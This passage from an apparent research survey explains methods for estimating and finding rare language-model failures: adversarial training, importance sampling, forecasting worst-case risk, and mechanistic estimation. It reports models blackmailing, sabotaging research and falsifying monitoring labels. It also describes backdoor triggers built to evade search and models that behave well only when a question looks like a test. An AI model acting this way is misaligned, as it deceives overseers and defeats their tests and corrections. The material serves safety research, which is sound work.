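| Time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless sentences blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Adversarial training roughly halved the rate at which contractors found failures, but with the tool they still found more than two an hour. The attacks that beat the final classifier worked nearly as well on earlier versions, so most of these weaknesses were already there and training had not removed them. When the researchers attacked the classifier themselves, they found more blatant injuries than the contractors had, partly because they used different strategies. The time needed to find a failure therefore depends on who is searching as well as the model.

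The ordinary stories did not help measure progress because, with two misses among 2,447 injuries, the true miss rate could be as high as about 0.3% both before and after training.

A classifier that predicts failures can also narrow the search. Suppose it flags 1% of ordinary questions, and these include 90% of all failures. If the overall failure rate is one in a million, the overseer needs about 33,000 flagged questions for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Among the unflagged questions, the failure rate is about one in 10 million, so the same chance of seeing a failure takes about 30 million samples. A classifier that learned from known failures is most likely to miss failures that look different from them.

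### Estimating failures too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested four estimation methods on small models with one, two or four layers. They gave the models random sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words) and estimated how often a model would pick a particular token as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens with true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, which they had measured with about 4.3 billion samples. Each method could call the model only about 65,000 times.

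Two of the methods use importance sampling. The first makes an input token more likely to be sampled if the gradient suggests that the token pushes the model towards the target. The second changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find tokens that have this effect only in combination. The second method did better on the larger models, where such combinations probably matter more.

The other two methods work without finding a failing input. The better one splits the model's final activations into two uncorrelated parts, then combines the first part from each sample with the second part from every sample. This turns 65,000 samples into about 4 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token. It is accurate only if the two parts are independent, which is a stronger condition than being uncorrelated.

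Importance sampling was the most accurate method overall, but its estimate was often zero when the search found no failing input. Wu and Hilton used the true rates to adjust all the estimates before scoring them. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) objects that nobody would know those rates in practice.

Parulekar and Liu instead use multilevel splitting, which starts with typical activations, discards those furthest from producing the target, and replaces them with altered copies of the rest. If a tenth survive each round and it takes seven rounds to reach the target, the estimated probability is 0.1⁷, or one in 10 million. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, multilevel splitting beat the recombination method on the one-layer and four-layer models and nearly tied with it on the two-layer model. The recombination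 method tends to overestimate, so it can score better when underestimates count much more, as they do for an overseer worried about catastrophes.

### Rare answers to a single question

A model's answers are partly random, so it can also fail in only a few of many attempts at the same question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models 313 harmful requests. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the most likely next token, it gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them. With random choices and 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

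Angell and colleagues estimated such rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling by drawing answers from an altered copy of the model. They added a vector to the copy's activations to make it less likely to refuse, then weighted each harmful answer by the ratio of the two models' probabilities of giving it. With 500 samples, they could estimate a rate of around one in 10,000.

The altered copy must be able to produce every answer that the original can. One way to ensure this is to mix some of the original's probabilities into the copy's at every token. This keeps the weights finite, but if the original makes up a tenth of the mixture, a 100-token answer could still have a weight of up to 10¹⁰⁰.

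An estimate of how often a model gives harmful answers to one wording of a request can be badly wrong for another wording. Llama 3.1 8B's estimated rate of harmful answers to a request for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes was about one in 8 million, but it was 28% for the worst of 25 rewordings.

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a model's predictions with those of a version modified not to refuse. They measure how often various blends comply with a harmful request, then extend the trend to the original model. This method needed up to 30 times fewer samples than plain sampling to distinguish requests that Qwen 3 4B never complied with in 100,000 attempts from those it sometimes did. The trend is empirical and may not hold for other models or behaviours.

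Both approaches rely on an altered model that fails in the same way as the original but more often. Removing refusals makes harmful advice common, but it might not affect a hidden tendency to lie about one drug trial.

### Forecasting from a small sample

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to estimate how risky the worst question in a much larger deployment will be. They measure each test question's chance of producing the bad behaviour and study how the highest chances grow with the number of questions.

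Suppose that in a test of 1,000 questions, the ten riskiest each have at least a 10⁻⁶ chance of failure, and the riskiest has a 10⁻⁴ chance. From the top 1% to the top 0.1%, the size of the exponent falls from 6 to 4, or to two thirds of its value. If the pattern continues, it falls to 2.67 for the top 0.01% and 1.78 for the top 0.001%. The riskiest of 100,000 questions should then have about a 1.7% chance of failure. Jones and colleagues fit this pattern to the ten riskiest test questions, so the forecast is sensitive to which questions happen to be in the test.

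Tests of this method used requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological agents, all written by a language model. Forecasts of the worst-case risk across 90,000 requests, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. When used to choose between a cheap and an expensive model for writing attacks, the forecasts were right about which was better 63% of the time, and 79% when the options differed more than a hundredfold.

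These forecasts assume that test questions come from the same distribution as those in deployment, and that risk rises smoothly from ordinary questions to the worst ones. A backdoor that responds to one input in 10 million and leaves similar inputs unaffected would not show up in the trend.

### Estimating catastrophe without sampling

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of alignment, want to calculate a model's failure rate from its weights. Their *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) describes a hypothetical detector that classes an action as catastrophic only if 20 features of the action are all unusually large. If each feature is large 1% of the time and they are independent, researchers can calculate the failure rate as 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, without finding a catastrophic input. But if all 20 features had the same cause, the rate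 would be 1%.

Dependence can also build up between a network's layers. Suppose one layer calculates a complicated yes-or-no property of the input, and the next layer calculates it again and checks whether the two results match. The results always match, but a method that models one layer at a time and doesn't capture how the property depends on the input treats them as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

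The more recent plan in the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) is meant to track such connections. Researchers would record the structure a model acquires during training, use that record to estimate how often the model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model to lower the estimate. The estimator must be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it never relies on unobserved behaviour resembling observed behaviour.

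The plan depends on the Matching Sampling Principle, a conjecture that for any kind of network, some mechanistic estimator does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that kind. The Center has an algorithm that beats sampling for one simple kind of network when the inputs follow a normal distribution. But trained networks are far from random, and the plan still needs a full method for describing their structure, a way to handle realistic inputs, and a mathematical definition of good behaviour.

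Training a model against an estimate of its failure rate would improve on adversarial training if the estimate covered failures nobody had found. Wu and Hilton point out that the two methods are essentially the same when the estimate comes from importance sampling, because that estimate depends on the failures that the search finds. Training against an estimate based on activations could reduce failures that no search had found. But it would also favour any change that lowered the estimate without lowering the real failure rate, so the estimator would have to stay accurate as the model was trained against it.

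### Do fixes spread to failures nobody found?

Training on one kind of failure sometimes helps with others. In the experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, each additional round of training made the classifier better at blocking attacks aimed at its earlier versions. But these attacks had much in common, and Wu and Hilton note that protection against one search method generally carries over poorly to another.

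Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied a broader failure. They put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then compared several kinds of training data:

| Training data | Misbehaviour in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|
| No additional training | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 15% |
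| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 3% |
| The same, with nearly three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | about 1% |

The advice data achieved this with 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the larger set of similar dilemmas. It also produced the best overall result on a separate automated audit. Training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained this way, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it still misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations unlike its training data.

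The quality of the reasons seems to matter more than the topic. To make the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

These results support teaching a model why some behaviour is wrong, but they concern a failure with a fairly general cause. Kutasov and colleagues attribute the misbehaviour mainly to gaps in safety training, which let the model fall back on patterns from its original training text, including science fiction about AI. Teaching the model better reasons could fill many of these gaps at once. But it might not stop a model from deliberately lying about one drug trial, because that model might already be able to explain why lying is wrong.

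The separate audits also cover only a limited range of situations, and new failures keep appearing. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* described cases in which leading models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud or falsified labels used to monitor AI. It is unclear how long such fixes last. Kutasov and colleagues found that their improvements survived further training, but the further training was also about avoiding harm. In a later project on automated fixes for ten alignment failures, Anthropic did not test whether the gains would survive extensive training on other tasks.

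### Triggers that no search can find

A search works best when some inputs come closer to failure than others, because it can then improve its guesses step by step. Cryptography can remove this guidance, as in the backdoor that responds only to a valid digital signature. A model could also misbehave only when its input's SHA-256 hash, a 256-bit fingerprint, has one particular value. Finding an input whose fingerprint is close to that value doesn't help to find one that matches, and trying inputs at random would take about 2²⁵⁶ attempts.

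Wu and Hilton use SHA-256 to show that a rate can be easy to estimate even when searching for the input is hopeless. If we treat an input's SHA-256 fingerprint as random, each possible value has a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. But this low probability gives no protection against attackers who chose the input first and then calculated its fingerprint, because they can send that input whenever they like.

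The Alignment Research Center considers a model that misbehaves whenever its input satisfies a certain 3-SAT formula. Each clause excludes an eighth of all inputs, so a random formula with 500 clauses accepts, on average, about one input in 10²⁹. This estimate could be far too low if training selected the formula because it accepts many inputs. The Center proposes watching the training process, because whatever selected the formula left evidence there. Inspecting the finished model may not be enough, because scrambling code can hide how it works, as in the backdoor game.

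Other triggers are hard to imitate. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. A tester can write that date in a prompt, but the model might respond only to evidence that nobody can produce yet, such as the solution to a puzzle that people are likely to solve by then.

A model that recognises the search can pass it by behaving well whenever a question looks like a test. The search then misses the failures, which occur on questions that look real. Suppose the model mistakes one test question in a million for a real one, and misbehaves when it does. A search with 100,000 questions has only about a 10% chance of catching it, even if it misbehaves on every real question of the same kind. The Alignment Research Center hopes to detect such models by estimating the rate of these mistakes instead of waiting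 for one.

AISI lists a related open problem called eliciting bad contexts, which is to determine whether a model contains enough information for someone to construct the situations in which it would behave maliciously. A solution would give the overseer inputs to test, based on what would trigger that behavior in the model.

### What an unsuccessful search proves

Suppose a search finds no failures, which leaves the overseer confident that the failure rate under the proposal is at most b. Let U be the set of questions the search could never have proposed, and suppose that no other question is more than c times as likely in ordinary use as under the proposal. Then:

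failure rate under μ ≤ μ(U) + c·b

If the classifier flags 1% of ordinary questions, and the overseer checks 300,000 random flagged questions and finds no failure, the overseer can be 95% confident that the model fails on at most one flagged question in 100,000. Failures on flagged questions then make up at most one in 10 million of all questions. But the check doesn't cover U, the other 99% of questions, so the bound on the overall failure rate is slightly above 99%.

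To bring that down, the overseer has to sample the unflagged questions too. If it checks another 300,000 of these and finds no failures, the overall bound is about one in 100,000, roughly what 300,000 plain samples would have given without the classifier. The search was still worth doing because it was far more likely to find any failures that existed. But it can't improve the overall bound much unless the overseer has some other reason to believe failures outside the flagged set are rare.

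The search gives no bound on how often the model answers any single question in U dishonestly. The model could do so every time without changing any result the overseer has seen.
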